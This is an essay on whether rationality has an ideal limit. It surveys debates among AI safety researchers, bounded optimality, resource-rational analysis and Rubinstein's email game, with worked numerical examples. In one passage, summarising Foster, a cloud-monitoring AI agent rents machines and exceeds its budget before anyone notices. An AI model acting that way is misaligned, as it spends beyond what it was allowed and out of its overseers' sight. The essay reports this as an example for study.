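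Physicists have learned a lot from limiting cases, as Einstein did from thought experiments about ever higher speeds. Ngo asked whether the same method would have led anyone to evolution. A naturalist before Darwin who understood fitness roughly as the number and quality of an organism's offspring might have studied the extreme case of a creature that lives forever or has infinitely many young. Ngo was unsure that this would have helped, although he noted that Thomas Malthus did something a little similar when he studied populations over the long term. He thinks "perfect fitness" makes no sense even in the modern theory. One animal can be fitter than another without there being a fittest possible animal.

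AIXI was the leading candidate for the limit of intelligence, so its dependence on the choice of universal machine gives this view some support. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who accepts a form of rationality realism, has admitted that this dependence bothers him. But AIXI is only one definition of the limit, and a better one may turn up.

### Can the theory do without an ideal?

Abram Demski disliked the essay because it misdescribed his reasons for doing formal research. He thinks rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, and that this hardly affects the case for studying it. Biologists treat fitness as an important subject without worrying much about exactly how real it is. Demski compares his position to telling biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution.

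Population genetics shows how a messy quantity can have a place in an exact theory. One of its central results is the Price equation. If offspring have the same traits as their parents, it reads:

```
change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)
```

Here *z* is a trait, *w* is fitness, measured as the number of offspring, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together. Suppose half the beetles in a wood are green (*z* = 1) and half are brown (*z* = 0), and each green beetle leaves three offspring while each brown one leaves one. Average fitness is 2 and the covariance is 0.5, so the green share rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 50% to 75%. The equation is exact, but it doesn't explain why green beetles leave more offspring, and somebody has to count the offspring before using it. The delivery robot's expected utilities were exact in the same sense, once someone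 had filled in the table.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, added that even momentum stops being well defined in some kinds of curved spacetime, and that economists build useful models of demand, a much fuzzier concept. She expects a theory of intelligence to help AI engineers the way complexity theory helps programmers. A programmer who knows that a problem takes exponential time can expect to solve only small or special cases, even without knowing the best algorithm.

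Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that a theory of this kind would be precise enough to build on. People make complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be reliable enough that people working on the layers above can ignore it, as a programmer adding two numbers can ignore the circuits. An imprecise theory can support conclusions one step away, such as the conclusion from the theory of evolution that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. But Shah thought theories of ideal agency were at least two steps from advanced AI, because they would first have to change how people do machine learning, and machine learning would then have to produce the AI.

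Filan objected that people have built companies on theories of management and governments on the theory of liberalism, neither of which is at all exact. Shah counted these as one step away from the theories. Filan also pointed out that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because its designers allowed for failures. Demski answered that security experts do not need precise predictions to be confident in a system, and that they look for an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be true of the actual system, and that an imprecise theory makes it hard even to state them.

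Shah's objection is in one way harder to answer than Ngo's, because it doesn't depend on the ideal being incoherent. Even a well-defined ideal agent could be too different from a neural network to help anyone make neural networks safe.

Demski also disputed that his field studies the limit of perfect rationality. He said it inherited that idea from Bayesian decision theory and has been trying to make it more realistic. He regards logical induction as a step in that direction, since its purpose is to deal with limited computing resources. Ngo replied that this method won't get far if the starting point is incoherent. He argued that if AIXI isn't worth studying, AIXItl probably isn't either, though he admitted knowing almost nothing about AIXItl. Demski agreed about AIXItl but not about the starting point, noting that probability theory began with gambling games and is now a precise tool for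 statisticians.

Not everyone shares Demski's view. Filan said that if he stopped believing in a neat theory of rationality, he would be less interested in AIXI and reflective oracles and more interested in experiments on deep learning.

### Circles and ellipses

One reader defended the search for simple laws with a story about early astronomy. In the story, one group believes that the planets follow a simple mathematical rule, which must be a circle. Another group believes that nature is too complicated for such rules and that there will always be exceptions. The first group is wrong about circles and has to patch its theory with epicycles, smaller circles that ride on the larger ones. But whoever works out the orbits will be continuing the first group's search, because the second group has no reason to keep looking. Johannes Kepler, who replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609, fits this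 description.

Ngo replied that planets are an unusually easy case. Sociologists studying happiness, or investors studying why start-ups succeed, can make progress by experiment without expecting a simple law. Theorists in the same fields may spend years on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications. Another reader cited a well-known experiment with jam, which suggested that too much choice puts customers off. The reader added that supermarkets, which run thousands of experiments in their own shops, find that the effect depends on the product, the location and the time of year.

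The story about planets can't settle the matter, because each side can choose a science that supports its view. Defenders of simple laws rightly point out that planetary motion looks easy only now that someone has explained it, and that computation, the field closest to AI, turned out to be very lawlike.

Another reply drew an analogy with flight. Birds are very complicated, but engineers built machines that fly faster than any bird without understanding most of how birds work. The analogy helps a designer who is free to choose a simple mechanism. It helps less with today's neural networks, because developers train them without choosing the mechanisms that form inside. Someone trying to predict what such a network will do is in much the same position as someone studying a bird.

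### One frame among several

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, objects to the agent model even when nobody assumes that the agent is ideal. He says that dividing the world into an agent and an environment is a frame, meaning a simplified way of looking at things that influence the future. He thinks the frame has been so successful that people have forgotten it is one, as if they had modelled a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump and then forgotten the difference.

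Flint thinks the model works for a program that plays Atari games, and mostly works for a robot vacuum cleaner. He mainly objects that the model treats the agent's policy as fixed while the world around the agent changes. He examines six cases in which people and machines view themselves or each other as agents, and finds something hidden in each.

A person who knows she should file her tax return may see no harm in leaving it until nearer the deadline. She assumes that her way of deciding is fixed, so she expects to still think it worth doing next month. But she may change in the meantime and forget, and each time she puts something off, she becomes a little more likely to do so again.

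Inverse reinforcement learning is another case. A program observes a person's behaviour and infers which values would explain it. The standard method assumes that these values stay the same, because if they could change freely at every step, almost any values would fit the behaviour. A program that observes a child will therefore tend to project the child's present values onto the adult. When the child changes, the program has to find one fixed set of values that explains both stages, and it may act on the wrong one. Flint allows that the method might be made to work if the values could change only slowly.

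The remaining example is a person designing an AI. If she pictures it as an agent, she expects it to run one unchanging decision procedure from the day it starts work. She then seems to face a choice between solving a wide range of philosophical and technical problems before that day and releasing a powerful system that may do things she would not approve of. Flint calls this a false choice because other designs are possible. But a designer who never considers them will build the kind of machine the model describes.

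The assumption of a fixed policy still allows for learning, because the situations that a policy covers can include everything the agent has observed so far. AIXI, for example, learns from experience but has a fixed policy in this sense. The taxpayer could use the same model to predict, from her own record, that she will put the job off again. The model can't easily represent a change to the agent that doesn't come through its observations, such as a fall that damages the robot's processor or an engineer rewriting its code.

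Flint considers repairing the model by letting actions alter the policy itself. If every part of the policy can change, he says, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold, and neither do economists' conclusions about rational actors. Making the model more realistic in this way therefore means giving up many of the results that made it attractive. Demski and Garrabrant, whose work inspired Flint's critique, try to adapt the theory to embedded agents. Flint would rather look for a replacement for the agent model, but he has only suggested places to look, such as Rodney Brooks's work on robots that behave intelligently without internal representations.

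Laurent Orseau and colleagues have shown a more modest way to treat the agent model as one option among several. Their program watches an object move through a maze and compares how well its movements are explained by treating it as an agent with a goal or as a device that mechanically turns inputs into outputs.

### Where an AI agent ends

Any division into agent and environment needs a line between the two, and in current AI agents it is hard to say where that line is. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how most of them work. At the centre is a large language model, which only produces text. Around it is a runtime, ordinary software that engineers have written, and the two work in a loop:

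1. The runtime puts together a prompt from the user's goal, descriptions of the available tools, stored memories and earlier results.
2. The model writes out some reasoning and a request, such as a web search.
3. The runtime reads the request and carries it out if the rules allow.
4. The runtime adds the result to the prompt and starts again, until a stopping condition applies.

The "Cartesian cut", named after Descartes's division of mind from body, is the boundary between an AI agent's model and its runtime. Brains have no such boundary, because the parts that predict are densely connected to the parts that move muscles and store memories. The agent's rules for stopping, retrying and remembering can all be outside the model, which has access to them only if the runtime writes them into the prompt.

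Suppose a runtime stops after three failed attempts, and an engineer raises the limit to thirty. The system will now look far more determined, although the model is the same. Whether "the agent" has become more determined depends on whether that term covers the runtime as well as the model.

| What counts as the agent | Its actions | Its environment |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The text it produces | The runtime, the tools and everything beyond them |
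| The model and the runtime | The searches, file changes and other steps that the runtime carries out | Websites, files and users |
| The model, the runtime and the people supervising them | Whatever the people allow to go ahead | The rest of the world |

A theorist can apply the mathematics of agency to any of the three, but may get different answers. If the runtime drops an old instruction from memory, the model may respond sensibly to every prompt it receives while the system as a whole contradicts itself. Researchers who measure inconsistency in AI systems therefore need to specify which of the three they measured.

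Seemingly superficial changes to a prompt's format or a tool's description can change what a system does, even when the task is the same. A model can also look less capable than it is because engineers have connected it badly to its tools, and a small repair may then produce a large, unexpected improvement in performance. A safety test of a model with one runtime may therefore be weak evidence about how the same model behaves with another.

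According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the boundary between model and runtime is also moving. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning on long sequences of tool use, which teaches the models when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from mistakes. Companies may also sell the model and its runtime as a single product, which hides the boundary from users. Both trends make it more natural to treat the whole system as one agent, so this objection may weaken with time. They also make oversight harder, because engineers can inspect and change a rule in the runtime much more easily than a habit a model has learned.

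In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) suspect that the boundary around an agent is only a human convenience, because people like to divide the world into objects with borders. Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent, and some broad formal definitions would include thermostats and perhaps soap bubbles. Gardner and Baulin also argue that words like "beliefs" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematics of a language model and can obscure how it works. But the same argument would rule out the word "temperature", which adds nothing to the equations for individual molecules. Physicists keep it because it makes prediction far easier, and "belief" deserves a place in descriptions of AI systems if it makes their behaviour easier to predict.

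### Ngo changes his mind

Ngo no longer holds the position he took in 2018. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, he was already hoping for a precise concept of intelligence. He said that people harnessed energy on a huge scale during the industrial revolution, although they had no precise concept of energy when it began. He expected the eventual concept of intelligence to be something a system can have more or less of. This was compatible with his 2020 view, since a quantity can have degrees without having a perfect limit.

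Ngo went much further in the comments on Alex_Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), an essay about what kind of field the theory of agency is. He wrote that his position had changed dramatically and that he now basically endorsed something very close to what he had called rationality realism, though he would have to reread his own essay to say how close. He thinks researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. He also endorsed another commenter's picture of a single field that includes Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution and Pascal's on probability, and said he would add game theory.

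Ngo has published little explanation for the change. When asked for one, he linked to the closest thing he had, and to a discussion of why the usual distinction between alignment and capabilities research is better understood as one between science and engineering. His 2024 post *Defining alignment research* draws that distinction and presents the lack of a principled understanding of neural networks as a core barrier to aligning advanced AI. This is a reason to want a theory, but it doesn't show that a neat one exists. Ngo has not published a point-by-point answer to his earlier arguments about messy minds and incoherent limits.

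Ngo is now working on a theory of "coalitional agency" rather than returning to the expected utility maximiser. In this theory, an agent consists of cooperating subagents, which may have subagents of their own. The standard theory treats difficulties in bargaining between agents as messy details, but he takes them as hints that it is missing something. *Richard Ngo's Shortform* describes the principles of agency as scale-free, meaning that the same ones apply to small and large systems, so he thinks that economics and sociology bear on AI alignment. He hopes eventually to find the subagents inside neural networks by searching for the patterns of interaction that his theory predicts. One reader objected that current networks are probably too messy to have such a neat structure, which is close to what Ngo argued in 2018.

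## The case for modelling agents with limited time and computing power

Ngo doubted that scaling down an incoherent ideal could fix it. Some researchers avoid this problem by not starting from an ideal agent. They still use the mathematics of optimisation, but they build limits on time, memory and information into the problem and look for the decision method that does best within those limits. A real machine or brain could, in principle, meet the resulting standard.

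### Good enough

Herbert Simon started this line of research in 1955. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* explains his idea with the example of a search for a flat. To maximise expected utility, a tenant would have to list every flat on the market, value each one, estimate her chances of getting it and compare the results. She would have no good way to estimate some of those chances, such as the chance that flat B will still be free if the landlord of flat A turns her down. Simon proposed "satisficing" instead, in which the tenant sets a threshold for what is good enough and takes the first flat that reaches it. She needs no probabilities and can forget each flat she rejects.

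On a common reading, Simon held that satisficing is the proper standard of rational choice rather than a poor substitute for maximising. A tenant who stops looking when she finds a good enough flat would then be choosing rationally. But a tenant with a very low threshold can satisfice by taking the first flat she sees, and working out the right threshold may be as hard as the maximising she wanted to avoid.

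In simple cases the best threshold is easy to calculate. Suppose that flats are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1 and that each viewing reduces the tenant's payoff by 0.02. The best threshold is then 0.8. If she has found a flat of that quality, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, and if it is, it will be better by 0.1 on average. The expected gain from another viewing is therefore 0.02, which equals the reduction in her payoff. However, the calculation assumes that she knows how quality varies across the city, which a newcomer doesn't know.

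The philosopher John Pollock extended the idea from single choices to plans. He thought people should adopt a good enough plan for the week and keep looking for small improvements to it, since a week with 300 yes-or-no decisions allows about 10^90 plans, too many to compare.

### Cherniak's minimum

Christopher Cherniak, another philosopher, applied similar thinking to beliefs in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. Idealised agents never contradict themselves. But 140 separate beliefs allow 2^140 combinations of true and false, or about 1.4 × 10^42, and a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. (The encyclopedia calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

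Cherniak therefore proposed a weaker standard, minimal rationality. A minimally rational agent takes some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate, and it sometimes removes some of the contradictions among its beliefs. He thought it would be irrational for a person to try to remove all of them, because people usually have better things to do. Ngo could cite Cherniak in support of his own view that it is fine for some of his moral intuitions to conflict.

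The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that such conditions are too weak to describe an agent, because someone who removes a few contradictions, but only on Tuesdays, would satisfy them. Cherniak also developed a theory of "feasible inferences", which requires more of people when they can easily recall the relevant information. This raises the minimum but doesn't identify the best that a limited agent could do.

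### The best program for a machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian proposed bounded optimality as a standard for agents with limited time and computing power. They compared it with three older standards.

| Standard | What the agent must do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Take the action with the highest expected utility at every instant | Choosing takes time, so no real agent can do this except in trivial environments |
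| Calculative rationality | Eventually produce the action that was best when it started thinking | A chess program might take 10^50 times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, carry out the best possible combination of calculations and action | Finding that combination is often harder than the original decision |
| Bounded optimality | Run the program that does best out of all those its machine can run | Somebody or something has to find the program |

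In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is:

```
l_opt = argmax  V(l, M, E)
       l in L_M
```

Here *M* is the machine, *L_M* is the set of programs it can run, and *E* is the set of environments it might face, with a probability for each. *V* is the expected utility of running program *l* on *M*. The utilities are the designer's, and the program need not contain any.

The definition of perfect rationality differs only in that it picks the best of all possible rules for turning observations into actions, including rules that no program on the machine could follow in time. A chess program that searches to the end of the game would find a perfect move but run out of time and lose. Russell and Subramanian treat the clock as part of the environment, so a program that plays slightly worse moves in time scores higher. A machine can always meet their standard, because a finite machine can run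 only finitely many programs and at least one of them must be the best.

Limits can also change how rational agents treat each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If unlimited agents play a known number of rounds, their only equilibrium is to betray each other every time. In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if the players' memories are small enough relative to the number of rounds.

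Russell and Subramanian tested their approach on a simulated mail sorter. Letters arrive at unpredictable intervals, and the machine has to read each postcode before the next letter comes. It can use quick, inaccurate neural networks or slow, accurate ones. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware, because a quick reading was ready if the next letter came early. The proof of optimality covers only programs that run ready-made procedures in sequence, where the designer already knows each procedure's accuracy and speed.

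### One sample or three

Their simplest theorem covers problems where each second of thought lowers the value of the result by the same amount. The best program then runs the single procedure with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from the time it takes.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options, one that earns a prize of 1 and one that earns nothing. The agent thinks by drawing samples, which could be quick mental simulations or noisy observations. Each sample independently points to the better option with probability 0.7, and the agent follows the majority. With three samples, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

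| Samples | Chance of choosing the better option | Net gain if a sample costs 0.05 | Net gain if a sample costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a guess) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.634 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.587 | 0.787 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.372 | 0.812 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per sample, taking one sample is better than taking three. The two extra samples raise the chance of success by 0.084, so they are worth taking only if the penalty is below 0.042 per sample. With a penalty of 0.01, the best fixed number of samples is eleven.

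An agent with free computation would go on sampling until it was practically certain. At 0.05 a sample, a limited agent that imitated this thoroughness by taking eleven samples would do worse than one that tossed a coin. (Whether getting closer to an ideal is an improvement in general is a separate question, with its own theorems.)

Something similar may explain probability matching, a well-known oddity in human choices. Suppose exactly one of two levers pays out each time, and 70% of the time it is the left one. Always pulling the left lever wins 70% of the time. People and other animals tend instead to pull each lever about as often as it pays out, which wins only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

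Edward Vul and colleagues offered an explanation for probability matching in a 2014 paper, "One and Done". They calculated how many mental simulations an agent should run per decision if time spent on one choice delays all the later ones. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) report in *Resource-rational analysis* that the best number was very small, and that a single simulation is best when acting takes at most three times as long as simulating. An agent that imagines one outcome and bets on it will match probabilities. With higher stakes, the agent should run more simulations, and in experiments people do move from matching towards always picking the better option when more money is at stake.

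This agreement is only qualitative. It supports the idea that people think harder when thinking is worth more, but it does not show that they think by drawing samples. A bored participant who starts concentrating when the experimenter offers more money would produce the same trend.

### From machines to minds

Lieder and Griffiths, who work on computational models of the mind, turned bounded optimality into a research method called resource-rational analysis. Lieder (2020) describes the aim as redefining human rationality so that it means making the best use of limited time and mental resources. For a given situation, the resource-rational heuristic *h* is the one that maximises:

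```
expected utility of the result of using h
  − expected cost of the time and mental resources h takes up
```

The choice is limited to heuristics that the brain can carry out. For example, the brain might be able to count or recall a memory, but not apply Bayes' theorem directly. The drawback of using attention on this decision is that less is left for the next one.

The method has five steps:

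1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves.
2. Propose which mental operations are available and what each costs.
3. Find the best procedure built from those operations.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the assumptions about the problem or the mind and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

One success was the discovery of a strategy that nobody had described before. Participants chose between bets and had to click to see each payoff. A computer search for the best strategy suggested that, when the stakes were low and one outcome was much likelier than the others, people should look only at the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that paid enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy specifically in the kind of problem for which it was best.

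People do not always match the model. In one line of work on planning, participants achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and agreed with the best strategy about 55% of the time. In experiments on judging which way most of a set of dots is moving, people gather more evidence than would maximise their rewards, although psychologists have often criticised people for deciding too quickly.

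### Who decides how long to think?

An agent that considers whether more thinking is worth the time spends time considering it. It could then consider whether that extra thinking is worth the time, and so on without end. The statistician I. J. Good encountered a version of this problem in 1971, when he defined a kind of rationality that takes into account the time and effort of deliberation. A chess program that had to find the ideal set of positions to examine before each move might spend longer finding that set than choosing the move.

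Russell and Subramanian respond by optimising the agent's program rather than each decision. The designer works out once how much thinking is worthwhile, and the agent runs the resulting program. In Lieder and Griffiths's account, evolution, childhood development and learning do this optimisation for people, who therefore never have to solve the problem themselves.

The sampling example can include the effort of monitoring one's own thinking. A program could keep sampling until one option is two ahead, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. It would be right 84.5% of the time and use 3.45 samples on average. With 0.05 deducted for each sample, its average net gain would be 0.672, compared with 0.65 from a single sample. But it has to compare the totals after every sample from the second onwards. If 0.02 is deducted for each comparison, the net gain falls to 0.623 and the single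 sample is better again. The designer can discover this with one calculation that counts the comparisons, without an infinite series of calculations.

This reply stops the regress but leaves the agent's designer with a very hard problem. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^67,108,864 different programs. One of them plays the best chess possible on that machine under tournament rules, but Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which. In its strict form, then, the theory limits the agent's computing power but assumes that its designer's is unlimited. Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which is easier to prove things about because it ignores constant factors in speed. Evolution and learning have limited information as well, so Lieder and Griffiths allow the best heuristic to be best only given the information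 those processes have acquired so far. They add that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

### Choosing the costs to fit the behaviour

A more damaging objection is that the modeller can choose the penalty for using time and computing power. In the sampling example, one sample is the best fixed number if the penalty per sample is between 0.042 and 0.2, and three is best if it is between about 0.026 and 0.042. Above 0.2, the agent should guess without sampling. Every odd number of samples is best at some penalty, so a modeller who sets the penalty after watching the agent can call whatever it did rational. Resource-rational analysis makes this more tempting because its last step allows revisions when a prediction fails.

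We can test the model by estimating the cost per sample in one situation and using it to predict behaviour in another. If a person takes one sample when the prize is 1, her cost per sample should be between 0.042 and 0.2. If the prize rises to 10 and nothing else changes, she should take between 5 and 17 samples. If she still takes only one, the model is wrong about her, because a cost high enough to explain that choice would contradict the first observation.

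In *Introduction*, a survey of research methods in this field, Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014) describe a similar worry that models with many adjustable numbers can fit old data closely but predict new data badly. They also describe the economist Reinhard Selten's measure, which penalises models for allowing many outcomes. It is the share of observed outcomes that a model allows minus the share of all *possible* outcomes that it allows. A model that allows everything fits all the data but scores 1 − 1 = 0. By this standard, the newly discovered betting strategy is better evidence for resource-rational analysis than any explanation of a bias that psychologists already knew about.

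Some of the costs of making a decision are easier to measure for AI agents, because operators can record computing time and see what they were charged. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, takes Simon's work as a theoretical foundation for studying these systems. He points out that an AI agent has to decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on a decision, as well as what to do. One of his examples is an agent that monitors a company's cloud servers, responds to a fault by renting more machines and running diagnostic tools, and exceeds its budget before anyone notices. Foster suggests judging such an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had. But the bill shows only what the computation cost, so someone still has to put a number on how bad a wrong decision would be, and an engineer who chooses that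 number afterwards can justify almost any amount of spending.

### One diner, two descriptions

Even when a model of a limited agent fits perfectly, it may not settle whether the agent is rational. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, gives the example of a diner who slightly prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles. When she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, she finds herself leaning towards the Xi'an noodles.

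Experimenters have found many such reversals. They appear to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition on preferences which says that if an agent prefers A to B when those are the only options, adding more options cannot make it prefer B to A. (The independence axiom of expected utility theory is a different condition, about gambles.)

In 2016, Andrew Howes and colleagues explained the reversals with a model in which the diner has a fixed ranking of dishes but only noisy access to it. Seeing that Xi'an noodles are clearly better than another dish gives her evidence that they are rather good. Aronowitz calls this a structural model and contrasts it with a dispositional model, adapted from work by Thomas Icard, in which the diner's preferences are just her tendency to produce certain samples, with no underlying ranking. Icard compares this to a Galton box, a board of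 pegs through which balls fall into a bell-shaped pile, although nothing in the box stores a bell curve.

Aronowitz gives both models the same mathematics, so their inputs and the resulting choices are identical, but they lead to different assessments of the diner. On the structural model, her preferences are consistent and she does as well as anyone could with her limited access to them, but she sometimes orders a dish she doesn't prefer. On the dispositional model, her choices always reflect her preferences, but those preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

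Ideal decision theory can't settle the choice between the structural and dispositional models, because its arguments concern only what an agent does, not how it works inside. Brain scans would help only a little. Finding a neatly stored preference ranking would count against the dispositional model, but failing to find one would not refute the structural model, since nobody has established what a stored preference has to look like. The structural model is the simpler account of very consistent agents and the dispositional model is the simpler account of very erratic ones, but people seem to be somewhere in between.

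Economists face a related problem when different models fit the same choices. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues report that Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, who model decision procedures, accept that this can happen and suggest using physiological measurements, survey answers and parsimony to choose between the models. This can work when the models describe different processes, but it helps much less with Aronowitz's two models, which describe the same process under different labels.

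The labels make no difference to predicting the diner's order, but they matter to a friend who orders for her and wants to get her what she prefers. On the structural model, the friend should try to work out her one true ranking and order from that, whatever else is on the menu. On the dispositional model, the right dish may depend on what else is on the menu. Aronowitz thinks the answer has to come from new norms for imperfect agents, perhaps about efficiency, partial coherence or how they learn, but she does not say what those norms are.

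### Judging a model by its predictions

Milton Friedman argued in his 1953 essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts what it is meant to explain, and that unrealistic assumptions are no objection in themselves. On this view, a model can ignore limits on time and computing power if it predicts well. His best-known example is an expert billiards player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming that he makes them *as if* he knew the relevant formulas and could calculate instantly, though he does nothing of the kind. Similarly, Friedman thought, firms behave as if they maximised their returns, because firms that fall too far short tend to go out of business.

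If he was right, building limits into a model is worthwhile only when it improves the predictions. The philosopher and economist Don Ross, whose argument Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues summarise, thinks that in economics it usually doesn't. He argues that economists mainly study markets, and that their theories of markets change little when individuals have limited rationality. He also expects no general model of the effects of those limits, because they vary so much from market to market. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues note that many researchers on bounded rationality would disagree.

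Predictions based on "as if" reasoning can be accurate under one set of conditions and fail under another. If each sample reduces the payoff by 0.0001, the best fixed number of samples is 53, and the limited agent picks the better option about 99.9% of the time. An observer who ignored this reduction and predicted that the agent would always pick the better option would be right almost every time. Nothing in the agent's choices would show that the prediction could fail. If time pressure then raised the reduction to 0.05 per sample, the best fixed number would drop to one, and the same prediction would be wrong 30% of the time.

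Weatherson, too, values decision theory for its explanations, but thinks its false assumptions matter because the explanations work only where real people differ little from the idealised decider. In the sampling example, the difference is small at 0.0001 per sample and large at 0.05.

The example also supports his refusal to treat the theory as advice. If an adviser told someone who finds computation harder to be as thorough as an agent who computes without effort, the advice would harm her. A model that includes her limits is less open to this objection, because it already accounts for how she differs from the ideal. For a forgetful shopper, for example, the best program would include writing a list.

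## Whether results about ideal agents hold for nearly ideal ones

Weatherson trusts decision theory's explanations where real people differ only a little from the idealised decider. This is safe only if a small change in the assumptions makes a small change in the conclusions, and sometimes it doesn't. A physicist who ignores air resistance will get the time of a pendulum's swing almost exactly right, and the error shrinks as the air gets thinner. But the physicist will also predict that the pendulum swings forever, and even the slightest air resistance makes that false.

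Some abrupt changes in the best action do little harm. The delivery robot without pads should switch from the short way to the long way once the chance of a fall passes 0.214, but near that threshold the two routes are almost equally good. If the robot believes the chance is 0.2 when it is really 0.22, it takes the wrong route and loses about half a point out of 100. An idealisation is more dangerous when the payoff also changes abruptly, which can happen when agents have to anticipate each other.

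### A hundred confirmed messages

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) examines what happens when two people have a great many of these layers of knowledge but not all of them. The example below uses numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* and adds details about the weather to make the story easier to follow.

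Lizzi and Joanna must each choose between plan A, which suits dry weather, and plan B, which suits wet weather. The chance of wet weather is 0.49.

| Weather | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 2 each | 0 each | 0 for the one who chose A, −4 for the one who chose B |
| Wet | 0 each | 2 each | 0 for the one who chose A, −4 for the one who chose B |

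Only Lizzi sees the weather. If it is wet, her computer e-mails Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1 in 100, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player then sees on her screen how many messages her own computer has sent, and makes her choice.

1. Lizzi's screen shows 0. The weather is dry, so A can never do worse than B, and B risks a loss of 4. She chooses A.
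2. Joanna's screen shows 0. Either it is dry (probability 0.51), or it is wet and the first message got lost (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). She is therefore 99% sure that it is dry and that Lizzi will choose A. For Joanna, A is worth 1.98 and B at most −3.94, so she chooses A.
3. Lizzi's screen shows 1. She knows it is wet, but she has had no confirmation. Either her message got lost (0.01), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.3%, and in that case Joanna's screen shows 0 and she chooses A. B is therefore worth at most −4 × 0.503 + 2 × 0.497, or about −1.02. A is worth 0, so Lizzi chooses A.
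4. Joanna's screen shows 1. Either her confirmation got lost, in which case Lizzi's screen shows 1 and she chooses A, or Lizzi's next message did. The odds are the same as in step 3, so Joanna chooses A.

The same reasoning applies to every higher number. In wet weather there is a 37% chance that the first hundred messages all arrive. Both players then know that it is wet, and know that the other knows, a hundred layers deep, and they still choose the plan for dry weather. If the weather were common knowledge, they could both choose B and get 2 each. (They could also both choose A, since neither would gain by switching alone, so common knowledge allows the better result without forcing it.)

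More reliable computers would not help, because the chance of losing a message cancels out in step 3. Even if only one message in a billion were lost, Lizzi would still think it slightly more likely that her last message was the one that got lost. The players can average 2 per game with common knowledge, but they average 1.02 if there is any chance of a lost message, however small.

But this jump depends on the players optimising exactly. Suppose each player chooses B whenever her own screen shows at least 1. With one message in a hundred getting lost, Lizzi would average 1.97 and Joanna 1.99. This rule is not an equilibrium, because Lizzi could gain about 0.01 per game on average by choosing A when her screen shows exactly 1. If she does, Joanna has a reason to choose A when *her* screen shows 1, and the same reasoning then applies to each higher number until neither player ever chooses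 B. Two people who ignored gains of that size, or for whom the effort of working them out outweighed 0.01, would keep nearly all the benefit of common knowledge and so could do much better than perfect optimisers in this game.

The result also depends on who learns what. *Faulty Communication* extends it to more realistic message timing and to larger groups that meet publicly but never all together. However, *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who leaves both players equally well informed, and they can then coordinate as long as messages fail rarely enough. For example, if the mediator writes once to each player, a player who receives the message expects a payoff of 2(1 − ε) − 4ε from B, where ε is the chance that the other player's message got lost. This is more than the 0 from A whenever ε is below a third.

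### A small doubt that helps

A little uncertainty destroys cooperation in Rubinstein's game, but it can create cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Perfectly rational players who repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times betray each other in every round. They will betray each other in the last round whatever happens before it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. In experiments, people often cooperate for at least part of the game.

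*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt is enough to change the result. Suppose two players, Row and Col, each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets −1. Row is rational, but Col thinks there is a 10% chance that Row can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying Col's last move.

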